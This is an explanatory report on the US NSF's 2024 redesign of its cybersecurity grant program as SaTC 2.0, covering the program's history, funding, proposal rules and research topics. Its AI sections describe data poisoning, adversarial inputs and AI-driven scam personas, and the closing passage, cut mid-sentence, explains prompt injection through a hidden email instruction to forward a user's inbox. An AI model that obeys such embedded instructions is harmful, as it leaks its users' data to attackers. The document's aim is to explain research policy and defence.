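# SaTC 2.0: The US National Science Foundation's 2024 Redesign of Its Cybersecurity Research Program

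## What was the SaTC program, and why did NSF redesign it?

Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace, or SaTC 2.0, is a US National Science Foundation (NSF) grant program for research and education in computer security and privacy. NSF opened it in December 2024 to replace Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC), its flagship program in the field for more than a decade. SaTC funded work on many topics, including medical devices, cloud computing, cryptocurrencies, hardware, web privacy and security education. By March 2023, it had awarded about $1 billion to nearly 3,000 projects, according to NSF's *Request for Information on Future Directions*.

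NSF is the federal agency that pays for basic research in most sciences outside medicine. It does little research itself and gives most of its money to universities as grants. Each of its main divisions, called directorates, covers a group of fields. The directorate for computer science (CISE) ran SaTC with those for social science, mathematics and physical science, engineering, and science education.

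A grant begins with a solicitation, NSF's formal call for proposals, which sets the topics, the budget limits, who may apply and how reviewers will judge the proposals. The solicitation for SaTC 2.0 is NSF 25-515. The researcher who will lead the project, the principal investigator (PI), writes a proposal, and the university submits it. NSF then convenes panels of outside experts to review the proposals, and its program directors use the reviews to decide which ones to recommend for funding. In fiscal 2008, 17 panels reviewed 399 proposals to an earlier NSF security program (NSF 2009). The 189 reviewers read about eight proposals each, so each proposal received nearly four reviews on average. NSF funded 82 of the proposals, or one in five, at an average of $402,000.

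### How old the program was

*Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (McDaniel and Koushanfar, 2023), the planning document behind the redesign, dates SaTC's founding to 2007. But in a March 2023 letter, NSF marked the program's tenth anniversary, which suggests it began around 2012.

NSF's own records support the later date and show no founding in 2007. In December 2007 the agency posted a security solicitation under another name, *Cyber Trust (CT)* (NSF, 2007). The Computing Community Consortium (2011), a body that helps computer scientists set research agendas, reported the launch of SaTC late in 2011 as the replacement for a program named Trustworthy Computing. A year later, Keith Marzullo, then the NSF division director responsible, presented slides to grantees that date SaTC from fiscal year 2012, which began in October 2011 (*Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)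 and Federal Cybersecurity Strategic Plan*, Marzullo, 2012). NSF's budget request for fiscal 2023 gives the same date in its chapter *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*.

NSF was funding cybersecurity research before SaTC existed, starting with a small program called Trusted Computing in fiscal 2001. Carl Landwehr arrived to run it a few weeks after the September 11 attacks. *Looking Backwards (and Forwards)* (Landwehr, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first call drew around 140 proposals and led to about 37 grants, on a budget of just under $5 million. The program grew into Cyber Trust in fiscal 2004 and Trustworthy Computing in fiscal 2009. When grantees met in June 2022, they celebrated ten years of SaTC and twenty years of NSF cybersecurity programs.

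In 2012, SaTC mostly added people from outside computer science. The first solicitation, NSF 12-503, *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, invited proposals from three "perspectives": technical work on trustworthy systems, social and economic research on attackers and defenders, and "transition to practice", which meant developing existing results into tools that people use. NSF expected to spend up to $50 million on 64 awards. The education and engineering directorates joined the following year.

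Total SaTC funding then grew slowly, from $113.37 million in fiscal 2012 to $139.31 million in fiscal 2021. The 2012 figure comes from NSF's fiscal 2014 budget chapter, also titled *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*. Of the 2021 total, $59.99 million came from the education directorate, whose share includes a scholarship program for students who go on to government security jobs. The computer science directorate's contribution rose by a fifth over those nine years, before adjusting for inflation. Meanwhile, the program's list of subjects had grown to 20 research topics, each with many sub-areas.

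### The consultation of 2023

When NSF asked for advice, it raised two problems, that long list and the new threats that kept appearing as more of daily life moved online. It made the request in a Dear Colleague Letter, a short notice it uses for purposes smaller than a solicitation. The letter is dated March 1, 2023 (Hunter 2023, *Dear Colleague Letter*), and the heads of all five participating directorates signed it.

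NSF asked which topics SaTC should add, which it should retire, and which of the remaining topics should take priority. It considered a topic ready to retire if the topic had matured enough for industry or a more applied government agency to fund it. Anyone could reply through an online form until March 24. Respondents had to name a topic, mark it as new or as one to drop, and explain in up to 500 characters why it belonged in the program. NSF promised not to change the program in response before October 2023.

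Retiring topics is the harder part of that request, and researchers had already tried it at the June 2022 meeting, where the organizers asked a panel what the field should "unlearn". Gene Tsudik, a cryptographer at the University of California, Irvine, said he would give up provable obfuscation and watermarking "in a second". He compared wireless sensor networks to unicorns, saying that many people had written papers about them but nobody had ever seen one. He also called machine learning and blockchains two viruses that security research was suffering from.

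A second process was already well under way when the letter went out. In the fall of 2022, several members of NSF's SaTC staff had asked Patrick McDaniel of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Farinaz Koushanfar of the University of California San Diego for a vision of the next ten years of NSF-funded security research. The two planned a workshop. According to its announcement page, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Secure & Trustworthy Cyberspace Vision 2.0 Workshop*, NSF would use the resulting document to write future calls for proposals. Topic suggestions and nominations closed on February 10, almost three weeks before the letter appeared.

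The workshop took place on March 8 and 9, 2023, in Richardson, Texas. McDaniel and Koushanfar count 87 participants (66 academics, 15 people from NSF and 6 from industry), though their appendix lists 89 names. The organizers brought 38 topics, drawn from earlier attempts to map the field and from their own judgment, and a brainstorming session added five more. Small groups wrote observations and recommendations for each of the 43 topics.

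Those notes became much of the vision statement, which is dated July 27, 2023. McDaniel and Koushanfar also drew on informal conversations and online forms, but they are open about how directly the workshop fed the text: several passages are breakout notes that they left unaltered, and many others had only light editing. The result runs to more than 200 pages, with 40 topic sections that mostly follow one template (a description of the area, technical work to do, likely impacts, and links to other disciplines). Above these sit four themes that the editors saw running through the discussions:

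- **Hardware and systems.** Today's processors, operating systems and clouds offer few firm security guarantees, so defenders keep patching. The editors want researchers to rebuild from hardware upward.
- **Robust generative models.** AI systems that produce text and images bring security problems that researchers do not yet understand well, and may also help find flaws in software.
- **Synthetic artifacts.** Fake voices, faces and whole personas have become hard to tell from real ones, which gives attackers a cheap way to win a victim's trust.
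- **Responsible cybersecurity.** This covers privacy and accountability, and also misinformation, unequal access to technology and the energy that computing uses.

The editors achieved the broad coverage they aimed for, but the document is much less useful as an answer to the question about retirement. The section on storage security comes closest to answering it. It says that past research has produced mature systems and that most future work is expected to happen alongside other fields, but it also lists about ten directions for new research. The document also has one section on sensor networks and two on blockchains. The sceptical view was at least represented at the workshop, since Tsudik attended.

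### How far it represented the field

The workshop was a respectable sample of academic security research. Participants included cryptographers, hardware specialists, network researchers and people from the social side of the subject, such as Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies the economics of privacy, and Joshua Tucker, a political scientist at New York University. Three participants worked at universities in Germany and Canada. Still, 66 academics is a small group compared with a program that had more than 1,000 active awards at about that time, according to Landwehr and colleagues. Eleven of the people listed in the appendix came from three universities: the host, the University of Texas at Dallas, and the two editors' own.

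Groups outside the universities were thinly represented. NSF's letter had invited comment from industry, non-profits and state and local governments, but the attendee list includes nobody from an advocacy group, a state or local government or a community college. Only six participants represented the companies that build or defend systems. McDaniel and Koushanfar write in their conclusion that the document incorporates the views of policy makers and the general public. Some of those views may have come through the online forms, but the editors do not report how many forms they received or who submitted them.

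Some attendees may also have had a conflict of interest. McDaniel, Acquisti and Amit Sahai of the University of California, Los Angeles, all appear in Marzullo's list of researchers with medium-sized SaTC grants from the program's first year. People who have built careers on a topic can judge what it still needs, but their stake in it makes it hard for them to propose that NSF stop funding it. NSF seems to have seen the problem, because its letter "especially" welcomed replies from people who did not hold SaTC grants.

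Those replies might have corrected the balance, but NSF does not appear to have published them, or even a count or summary. Outsiders therefore can't check which topics researchers wanted to drop, or whether NSF took the advice. By contrast, when federal agencies asked for comments that same month on a new national plan for cybersecurity research, they posted the responses online. These included *Comments in Response to Joint NITRD/NSF Request for Information* (2023) from ACM, the main professional society for computing.

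The vision statement is better read as the view of a well-connected group of academics, working with the officials who fund them, than as the view of the whole field. That does not make it a poor document, since funders usually commission the research agendas they want, and the workshop organizers openly invited nominations.

### The federal plans and the new solicitation

NSF could add topics without redesigning the program. The last solicitation under the old name, NSF's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* (NSF 24-504), added four: the security of open-source software, quantum computing, generative AI and supply chains.

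NSF says it is going further because its view of what needs protecting has changed. NSF 25-515, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, now describes cyberspace as an "ecosystem" that includes people, organizations, countries and the physical world as well as connected machines. In this view, research that looks only at the properties of computers and data will miss much of what goes wrong. How new this view is is debatable, since the 2012 solicitation already attributed attacks to weaknesses in both technology and human behavior and asked economists and social scientists to help.

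NSF names four federal strategies as a basis for the new program:

1. the Federal Cybersecurity Research and Development Strategic Plan of 2023
2. the National Privacy Research Strategy
3. the National Strategy to Advance Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing and Analytics
4. the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan, in its 2023 update

The most important of these is the *Federal Cybersecurity Research and Development Strategic Plan*, and NSF describes its solicitation, NSF 25-515, as "strongly aligned" with it. The National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies, published the plan in December 2023. Its priorities include security designed around people's needs and behavior, ways to establish trust at every layer of computing, and resilience, a system's ability to keep working under attack. NSF 25-515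 makes trust its central idea and defines it as confidence in the "security, privacy, and resilience of cyberspace". The solicitation also borrows the plan's aim of shifting the advantage from attackers to defenders, a phrase the council had taken from President Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023.

A 2014 law requires a new federal plan every four years, and NSF has tied SaTC to each one. It aligned the original program with the December 2011 plan, and in its fiscal 2023 budget request it promised a solicitation to match the 2019 plan. Timing therefore partly explains why NSF redesigned SaTC. The program had turned ten, McDaniel and Koushanfar describe a review of its mandate as a once-a-decade event, and a new federal plan had just come out.

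NSF cites the vision statement last among the documents behind the program, saying it "also informed" the design. Its influence was limited. McDaniel and Koushanfar devoted a full chapter to ways of getting research into use, including small grants that NSF could approve in about 45 days, but SaTC 2.0 has no category for such work.

None of the five documents that NSF gives as the basis for SaTC 2.0 is an evaluation of the original SaTC program. In 2012, NSF had hired the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research center, to study how to assess SaTC's impact, and it expected an evaluation framework by the end of fiscal 2013. NSF based its case for the redesign on descriptions of the threats and on what researchers and officials want to do about them, not on evidence that the old categories or topics had failed.

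The federal plan and the vision statement are not independent of each other either. Jeremy Epstein, an NSF program director whose name is on the first SaTC solicitation, co-chaired the interagency group that produced the federal plan. He also attended the Texas workshop and is a contact for SaTC 2.0. Three other NSF officials on the plan's writing team, Cindy Bethel, James Joshi and Cliff Wang, were at the workshop too, as were nine of the 17 NSF staff listed as contacts in the new solicitation. Such overlap is ordinary in a small specialty and probably helped the documents fit together, but it also makes their agreement weak evidence of a wider consensus.

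According to the government's grants listing, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (NSF SaTC)* (2024), NSF posted the solicitation on December 6, 2024, a little over 16 months after the vision statement. Engineering, one of the five directorates behind the 2023 letter, was no longer taking part, as Lewis-Burke Associates' *Funding Opportunity* (2024) noted. It had contributed only $3.25 million in fiscal 2021.

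## How did the proposal categories, budgets and rules change?

SaTC 2.0 has one category for research projects of all sizes and none for putting research into use. NSF also raised the limit on education grants and added a category for small projects on special topics. The table compares NSF 24-504, the last solicitation under the old name, with NSF 25-515, which replaced it.

| | NSF 24-504 (old) | NSF 25-515 (SaTC 2.0) |
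|---|---|---|
| Research | CORE: Small (up to $600,000, three years) or Medium ($600,001 to $1.2 million, four years) | RES: up to $1.2 million, four years |
| Moving research into use | Transition to Practice (TTP): same sizes as CORE | No category |
| Moving research into teaching | No separate option | Transition to Education (TTE): up to $50,000 within a RES budget |
| Education projects | EDU: up to $400,000, or $500,000 with an education researcher on the team | EDU: up to $500,000, or $600,000 for education research by a joint team |
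| Special topics | No category | SEED: up to $300,000, two years |
| Submission | Any time | Any time, with target dates in late September and late January |
| Keywords | One to three, all from NSF's list | One to six, the first from NSF's list |
| Limit per person | Four per fiscal year: two CORE, one TTP, one EDU | Four in any 12 months: two RES, one EDU, one SEED |
| Collaboration and BPC plans | Medium projects | Projects above $600,000 |
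| Directorates | Five | Four, without Engineering |
| Expected funding | $69 million a year | $60 million a year |
| Expected awards | 90 | 75 |

### One class of research grant

Every SaTC proposal must name a designation, the category in which NSF will consider it. Most research used to go into CORE as either a Small or a Medium project, and NSF considered each proposal for funding within its own size class. An earlier solicitation also accepted Large projects, but NSF stopped accepting them for fiscal 2022 and 2023, in the same revision that raised the Small limit from $500,000 to $600,000. NSF did not reinstate Large projects in NSF 24-504.

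The new RES designation covers everything from one person's exploratory study to a large team effort. NSF tells applicants to fit the budget to the work rather than the work to a budget figure, which is the closest it comes to giving a reason for the merger. It promises a balanced mix of awards "at all budget levels" but gives only a total of 60 RES awards, whereas the old rules listed 35 Small and 25 Medium. A researcher with a $300,000 project can therefore no longer tell how many awards of that size to expect.

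NSF changed the reviewers' instructions to match. In both solicitations, reviewers apply NSF's two general criteria: intellectual merit (how far the work could advance knowledge) and broader impacts (how it could benefit society). Under NSF 24-504, they also had to comment on whether a project's scope justified its cost, but only for Medium projects with several investigators. They now do so for every RES project. NSF also added "internal NSF review" as a way of judging proposals, alongside panels and individual outside reviewers, but did not explain when it would use internal review.

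Projects above $600,000, the old boundary between Small and Medium, still need a collaboration plan of up to two pages if they have more than one investigator. The plan can cover who does what, how the team will coordinate and which budget lines pay for the coordination. Reviewers comment on whether the plan shows that the investigators will work well together and whether the leaders have set aside enough time.

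A project above the threshold that involves a computing department also needs a Broadening Participation in Computing (BPC) plan, which describes how the investigators will help bring underrepresented groups into the field. Under the 2024 rule, reviewers check the plan for five elements: a goal backed by local data, the intended participants, the activities, a way to measure results, and a role for each investigator. NSF can return a proposal without review if either required plan is missing. A team that needs $620,000 therefore still has a good reason to ask for $600,000, though the merger now lets a project of that size run for four years instead of three.

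### Education and special-topic grants

The EDU designation funds work on cybersecurity teaching and training, from primary school to professional courses. Its basic limit rose from $400,000 to $500,000, but the condition for requesting an extra $100,000 above this limit became stricter. Under the old rules, a team qualified if it included both a cybersecurity expert and an education researcher and could justify the added cost. Under the new rules, the project must focus on education research, and the extra money must mainly support that research. Under both versions, teams must pay for an independent evaluator. The new limits applied only briefly, because NSF stopped accepting EDU proposals in July 2025.

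Unlike the other designations, SEED, short for Seedling, is open to proposals only after NSF publishes a Dear Colleague Letter that names a topic and a submission period. In the letter, NSF may also ask for a short outline first, or for a team with a particular mix of disciplines. The project description is limited to 10 pages instead of the usual 15. In its summary of the solicitation for clients, Lewis-Burke Associates presented SEED as a way to make the program "more flexible and nimble".

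NSF does not appear to have issued any such letter. It said it would list all active letters on the SaTC 2.0 program page, but in May 2026 the page described SEED and listed none. NSF also left SEED out of its forecast of 75 awards, which consisted of 60 RES and 15 EDU projects.

### When and how often researchers can apply

NSF 24-504 had no deadlines. SaTC 2.0 still accepts proposals at any time, but it sets target dates, and NSF warns that a proposal sent after one may miss a review panel. The first target date was September 29, 2025, almost ten months after the solicitation came out. NSF aims to decide within six months of the target date or the day the proposal arrives, whichever is later, so a team that submits in August may not get a decision any sooner than one that submits in late September.

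The keywords help NSF find suitable reviewers. Applicants used to choose up to three from a list of 21. The new list has 19, and only the first keyword has to come from it, so applicants can describe unusual work in their own words. NSF also dropped the required section on a project's relevance to SaTC, in which applicants had to justify their keywords. But the data management plan must now cover where the data comes from, including whether a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) generated it.

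The limit is still four proposals per person, but it is tighter in practice because it now covers any 12 months in a row. NSF used to count from October 1 to September 30, so a researcher could submit two CORE proposals in September and two more in October. The new limit applies to everyone in a senior role, and NSF will return a whole team's proposal if one member is over it.

The old rules allowed a researcher to submit four proposals a year, one of them for a TTP project. SEED has replaced TTP as the fourth type. When there was no SEED letter inviting proposals, a researcher could submit at most three a year, and only two after NSF paused the EDU designation.

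### Following the money

Expected funding fell by 13 percent, from $69 million to $60 million a year. The expected number of awards fell by 17 percent, from 90 to 75, but the old figure is doubtful because NSF's breakdown in the same passage (15 EDU, 35 Small and 25 Medium) adds up to only 75. If 75 was correct, the number of awards did not change and the average award fell from $920,000 to $800,000. If 90 was correct, the average rose slightly, from about $767,000 to $800,000.

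The budget limits offer a rough check. Suppose all 75 projects in the old breakdown had received the maximum:

- 15 EDU awards at $500,000 come to $7.5 million.
- 35 Small awards at $600,000 come to $21 million.
- 25 Medium awards at $1.2 million come to $30 million.

The total is $58.5 million, which is $10.5 million short of the $69 million and suggests that the breakdown left out about 15 awards. These are most likely TTP awards, since TTP is the only designation without a clear number of its own. However, TTP projects also came in Small and Medium sizes, and NSF may have counted them there.

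The new forecast also supports this interpretation. It includes 60 RES awards, the same number as the old Small and Medium awards combined, and still has 15 EDU awards. NSF therefore appears to have kept its plans for research and education and removed 15 awards and $9 million, an average of $600,000 per award.

That is only an inference from round numbers. NSF pays some grants in yearly installments, so one year's spending may differ from the full cost of that year's awards. The figure of 90 could also be left over from an earlier version. NSF does leave old text in its solicitations. For example, one passage of NSF 25-515 still gives fall 2024 as the expected date of the first meeting of SaTC 2.0 grantees, although the solicitation came out after that.

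The Engineering Directorate's exit probably explains only part of the cut, since it had contributed so little. Lewis-Burke Associates reported the exit without giving a reason, and NSF left it out of its list of changes. Engineers can still apply, because eligibility does not depend on a researcher's department, and integrated circuits remain among the program's example topics. But engineers no longer have a SaTC contact in the Engineering Directorate.

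The $69 million and the $60 million are each only part of NSF's SaTC budget, which was $139.31 million in fiscal 2021 and also covers the government security scholarships that NSF awards through a separate program. Comparing the $60 million with that total would wrongly suggest that funding collapsed.

### The end of Transition to Practice

TTP funded the work of turning a working prototype into a tool in regular use. A technology qualified only if it had passed lab tests, or at least shown promise as a proof of concept, and no one had yet evaluated or deployed it in real operation. A team might license it to a company or government user, or install it on networks shared by universities. NSF would not pay simply to keep a system running.

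Reviewers judged these projects partly as engineering, looking for development milestones, a deployment plan, a named group of early users and a team with skills in project management as well as research. Applicants also had to explain how the software would be sustained after the grant ended. They could keep it closed source only if they made a strong case for doing so.

NSF gives no reason for removing transition to practice (TTP). In 24-504, it had noted that the federal cybersecurity research plan counted TTP among six critical areas. In 25-515, NSF lists the removal in one line and elsewhere suggests that such work may suit the programs of its Technology, Innovation and Partnerships directorate. The most likely explanation is that NSF is leaving this work to that directorate, which exists largely to turn research into products and services.

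The one program NSF named was a poor substitute. Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice (PDaSP) funds ways to share and analyze data without exposing the people it describes, so most security tools fall outside it. It was also too late to apply, because the deadline in NSF's *Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice (PDaSP)* (2024) was September 27, 2024, ten weeks before SaTC 2.0 came out. Projects that did fit could receive substantial funding, between $500,000 and $1.5 million according to the program's page, *Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice (PDaSP)*. NSF later announced a first round of $10.4 million for 10 teams and has since archived the program's page.

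A closer match arrived in July 2025, when NSF (2025) opened a program called Translation to Practice, with the same initials as the old designation. It has three tracks:

- **Explore** extends an existing NSF research grant by up to two years, so that its holders can look for practical uses.
- **Translate** develops a more mature idea further.
- **Partner** requires an outside organization, preferably not a university, with one of its people in a senior role on the project.

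The program is open to almost every field of science, so a team with a security tool competes with chemists and engineers. Its budget of $30 million, for about 29 awards, is half what NSF expected to spend on SaTC 2.0 alone.

The vision statement does not settle whether the removal was a good idea. McDaniel and Koushanfar begin their chapter on the subject by noting that transition to practice "is not a research area" but a means of giving research an effect. That could justify moving it out of a research program. Their recommendations point the other way, because they wanted research agencies to do more of this work:

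- define what counts as a successful transition
- train researchers to document and maintain their code
- hold an event where possible users could see the tools
- let applicants cite past transitions in their proposals
- give program managers some freedom to make small, fast grants

They also asked universities to give researchers credit for failed attempts, and conferences to accept papers on the lessons learned.

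None of this strictly needs a TTP designation, and the technology directorate can do some of it better than SaTC could. Translation to Practice, for example, requires teams on its two larger tracks to take a seven-week course on finding users for their work. But NSF removed the old route seven months before it opened the new one. SEED does not provide the fast grants either, because researchers must wait for a letter and then write a full proposal.

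### Transition to Education

The vision statement supports one part of the new design, the optional TTE plan in RES. McDaniel and Koushanfar list teaching material based on SaTC projects among the ways to put research to use, along with new policy and services for community organizations. NSF made such teaching material part of RES through the TTE plan so that research and teaching would develop together.

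The plan is a separate document of up to two pages. In it, the team explains how it will turn its results into lessons, for a classroom or for informal learning, and how other teachers will get the material. NSF asks for eight things:

1. the educational need
2. what is new about the content
3. how the research will reach students and affect the cybersecurity workforce
4. who will use the material first
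5. how the team will try it out
6. how the material will last after the grant ends
7. whether experience from teaching will feed back into the research
8. a justification of the budget

The team also needs measurable targets for what students learn. Reviewers comment on whether the plan deals meaningfully with these points.

Much of this list comes from the old criteria for TTP, which also covered need, novelty, early users, deployment, continuation after the grant and feedback into research. NSF seems to have adapted its criteria for putting tools into operation to judge plans for putting lessons into classrooms. The new list omits the requirement that a team show evidence from earlier research that its technology could work. A TTE team describes lessons based on results it does not have yet, so reviewers will find it hard to judge how new or useful that content is.

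A TTP project could also cost much more, up to $1.2 million, while a team can spend at most $50,000 on a TTE plan. That $50,000 counts toward the limit on the RES budget, so a team already asking for the full $1.2 million would have to cut its research to pay for the teaching.

### An example: deploying a tested tool

Suppose three computer scientists have built software that detects tampering with network traffic. It has worked in the lab, and they want $900,000 over three years to install it on a network that several universities share.

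Under NSF 24-504 this was a standard Medium TTP project. The team could apply at any time of year, with a collaboration plan, a BPC plan, milestones and a letter from the network's operator. Reviewers would ask whether the tool was ready and whether the operator would use it. The application would use each investigator's one TTP slot for the year but neither of their two CORE slots.

Under SaTC 2.0, the three researchers would have to present the project as research and use one of their two RES places. They would need the same collaboration and BPC plans, but NSF now asks for contributions that advance the state of the art and apply generally. It also prefers work that is not limited to a single technology. A proposal to install a finished tool would probably not meet these criteria. It would have a better chance if the installation were an experiment, for instance one that studied how attackers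 adapt once the tool is running. The researchers could spend up to $50,000 of the $900,000 on course material about the results.

If the team only wants to deploy the tool, it has to apply outside SaTC. PDaSP would not suit the project, because the tool has nothing to do with sharing data. The project's budget is too large for the Explore track of Translation to Practice. The University of Illinois' *Grants for Translation of Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics Research into Practice* lists limits of $600,000 for Explore, $1.2 million for Translate and $2 million for Partner. The project would fit Translate, or Partner if one of the network operator's staff took a senior role. The first deadline for both tracks was November 18, 2025, more than 11 months after NSF removed TTP from SaTC.

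## What research does SaTC 2.0 ask for, and where does AI fit?

SaTC 2.0 funds research on whether people can trust computer systems that someone may attack. NSF uses "trust" to mean confidence that these systems are secure, private and resilient, "particularly in the face of malicious intent". In a hospital's records system, for example, security means an outsider cannot change a prescription, privacy means a curious employee cannot read a neighbor's file, and resilience means doctors can keep working while ransomware locks part of the system.

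NSF accepts that trust means different things in different settings, so it makes each team say which meaning it has in mind. Every proposal in the RES designation, the one for research projects, must do four things:

1. state the notion of trust it will study
2. describe the specific risk, malicious intent or threat model (who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want)
3. explain what it will add to the state of the art that others can apply elsewhere
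4. discuss evaluation, reproducibility, trade-offs and countermeasures, where they are relevant

The old rules in NSF 24-504 had three items: a threat model or specific risk, generalizable theories and methods, and the plan's trade-offs and risks. SaTC 2.0 adds evaluation, reproducibility, countermeasures and the statement about trust. NSF also now counts tools, datasets and empirical findings as contributions, alongside theories and methods, which helps a team whose main product is, for example, a large collection of real attack traffic.

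### Five topics in place of sixteen

NSF 24-504 listed 16 research topics, most with a long paragraph of sub-areas. NSF 25-515 lists five, each with one sentence on its aims and one giving examples. NSF did not say how the old topics correspond to the new ones, so the last column of the table is an approximate match based on the two lists.

| Topic in SaTC 2.0 | Some of NSF's examples | Closest topics in NSF 24-504 |
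|---|---|---|
| Computing and communication systems | Malware, access control, networks, secure software, integrated circuits | Authentication, cyber-physical systems, hardware architecture, hardware design, intrusion detection, networking, software, systems |
| Foundations | Cryptography, formal methods, game theory, quantum computing | Cryptography, formal methods, mathematics and statistics |
| Human aspects | Usable security, community norms, risks to people and organizations | Human-centric computing; social, behavioral and economic sciences |
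| Information ecosystems | Privacy technologies, information leakage, provenance, synthetic data | Privacy, information integrity |
| Cybersecurity and AI | Attacks on AI, attackers' use of AI, AI for defense, private machine learning | Data science, machine learning and AI |

The shorter list addresses the complaint about length that NSF raised in 2023, but it does not formally drop any subject. NSF tells applicants not to feel bound by the five topics and particularly encourages work that spans more than one. Still, some subjects are no longer explicitly invited. The old topic on information integrity covered misinformation and named elections, public health and child safety as areas where manipulated information could do serious harm. The new topic on information ecosystems covers provenance (the record of where data came from) and authenticity but does not mention misinformation.

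NSF also does not reserve grants for any of the five topics, so including AI among them only shows applicants that NSF considers it important. NSF did not divide its forecast of RES awards by topic, and "data science, ML, and AI" is just one of the 19 keywords on its list.

### What the AI topic covers

Most of this content predates SaTC 2.0. In NSF 24-504, NSF had already asked for research on generative AI as a tool for improving security, a threat to it, and a system that needs protection. The same paragraph covered attacks on models during training and use, and several ways of extracting private data from them.

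In NSF 25-515, the agency cut this description to two sentences and organized them around AI's "bidirectional role", meaning AI can both weaken and strengthen trust in cyberspace. The new description omits some of the old topics, including fairness, bias and the interpretability of models (how far people can understand why a model gives a particular answer). It does not name generative AI either, although that clearly still fits. NSF gives four examples of the research it wants.

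The first is attacks on AI systems. A machine-learning model learns statistical patterns from examples, and an attacker can look for inputs on which those patterns fail. The abstract of *Robust Machine Learning in the Realistic Open World*, an NSF grant for early-career faculty, describes how a small sticker on a stop sign could make a self-driving car mistake the sign for a speed limit sign. An attacker can also interfere while the model is learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behavior according to the rewards it receives. An attacker who inserts misleading sequences of actions and rewards into that process can teach the program to behave badly.

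Attackers also use AI against people. NSF's 2023 vision statement, *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0*, describes a "virtual human" with a realistic face, voice and life story that befriends a victim online, perhaps for months, before exploiting the victim's trust. The software can tailor each persona to its target's interests and biases, which a human swindler could do for only a few victims at a time.

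AI could help defenders with fuzzing, for example, which finds software bugs by running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs until one makes it fail. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, but reinforcement learning could use the results of earlier runs to choose the next input. Deciding what to reward is difficult because a security task, unlike a game with a score, often has no obvious measure of progress. More recent work gives AI a larger role. *From Texts to Shields* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the use of language models as agents that automate complex security tasks, and lists trust and transparency among the obstacles to deploying them. NSF asks for "responsible" use of AI in predicting, detecting and responding to attacks, but does not define the word.

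NSF's last example is privacy-preserving machine learning. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records and lets outsiders query it. Models often give more confident predictions for records they were trained on, so an outsider who already has someone's details may be able to work out whether that person was a patient there. This is called membership inference. One protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result. In its basic form, the probabilities of any given output with and without a person's record in the data differ by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Engineers can achieve a version of this guarantee by capping each record's influence on the model and adding random noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate.

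### What NSF took from the vision statement

Two of the four broad themes in the vision statement, robust generative models and synthetic media, are about AI. So are six of its 40 topic sections, which cover logic-based AI, reinforcement learning, trustworthy AI (including teams of people and machines), robust machine learning, generative AI, and machine learning for security.

NSF adopted the main idea, that AI is both a target and a tool. Work on robust models fits under attacks on AI, and work on automated detection fits under defense. Synthetic media falls under two topics. The AI topic covers attackers who use it, and the information ecosystems topic covers ways to establish where a piece of media came from.

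Some of NSF's general requirements also apply to problems raised in the AI sections. The vision statement notes that researchers can already prove some models safe against every attack within certain limits, but that those limits are often unrealistic. A proof might cover an attacker who changes every pixel of an image very slightly, but not one who uses a sticker. NSF prefers research that holds up against "strong, adaptive attackers". The vision statement also says that security researchers lack realistic data, because the real data is private and poorly labeled and contains few attacks. Under the new rules, building a better dataset counts as a contribution.

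It is hard to say how much of this NSF owes to the vision statement, because NSF 24-504 already covered most of it.

Several of the more specific proposals did not make it into the AI topic:

- **Logic-based AI.** These systems reason from explicit rules. The vision statement asks for ways to measure how well they resist attack, and whether they could protect statistical models from malicious inputs.
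- **Theft of models.** An attacker who can only watch a reinforcement-learning agent at work may be able to train a copy by imitation, and perhaps even a stronger one.
- **Human-AI teams.** Open questions include which tasks to give to the machine, when a person should believe its answer, and who is responsible when the team makes a mistake.
- **Detecting AI-written work.** The vision statement wants tools that spot plagiarism, and methods to stop bots from filling in the paid surveys on which social scientists rely.

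None of these topics is excluded, since NSF's lists are only examples. A project on model theft would fit easily under attacks on AI if it aimed to prevent the theft. Research on human-AI teams might fit under human aspects, though NSF does not mention AI there.

The omission of harm without an attacker is more serious. The vision statement raises concerns about businesses that rely on generative models without allowing for their randomness. It also describes a loop in which a model keeps giving the same answer until people accept it as true, whether or not it is. These cases are hard to fit into SaTC 2.0 because nobody intends harm.

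### Where NSF draws the line

NSF wants security, privacy, malice and threat to be central to a project. It suggests its ordinary computer science programs for projects where they are only a small part, and for projects on general reliability or resilience that "lack malicious or deceptive threats". The alternatives it names include Formal Methods in the Field, which brings mathematical proof to practical systems, and Cyber-Physical Systems, for machines that computers control.

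Even a project with a clear attacker may belong outside SaTC 2.0. Another program, Cybersecurity Innovation for Cyberinfrastructure (CICI), is where NSF sends work that only protects the computing facilities scientists use. Under one CICI grant, *Securing Research Cyberinfrastructures with Zero Trust and Agentic AI*, a team at Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi is building AI agents that continually check who may use such facilities and for what. The technique would suit SaTC 2.0's AI topic, but the project falls under CICI because it protects research computing facilities.

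NSF has also tightened its rule on offensive research. Under NSF 24-504, NSF discouraged work that was mainly about offensive techniques when it would harm existing systems or conflict with ethics, law or diplomacy. Under NSF 25-515, all mainly offensive work is out of scope, "especially" if it could do such harm. The vision statement had given offensive security its own section and suggested studying efficient attacks on reinforcement learning alongside defenses.

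Security researchers need to design attacks to test defenses, and NSF lists attacks on AI systems as a topic of interest. The word "primarily" is therefore important. A team that breaks chatbots in order to build and test a better safeguard should be within scope, while a team that only wants to break another chatbot is probably not.

### Case one: hidden instructions

A language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarize the day's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The assistant may follow that instruction, because nothing reliably marks it as data rather than a request from the user. This attack is called prompt injection, and it resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which an attacker types commands into a form meant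 for data.

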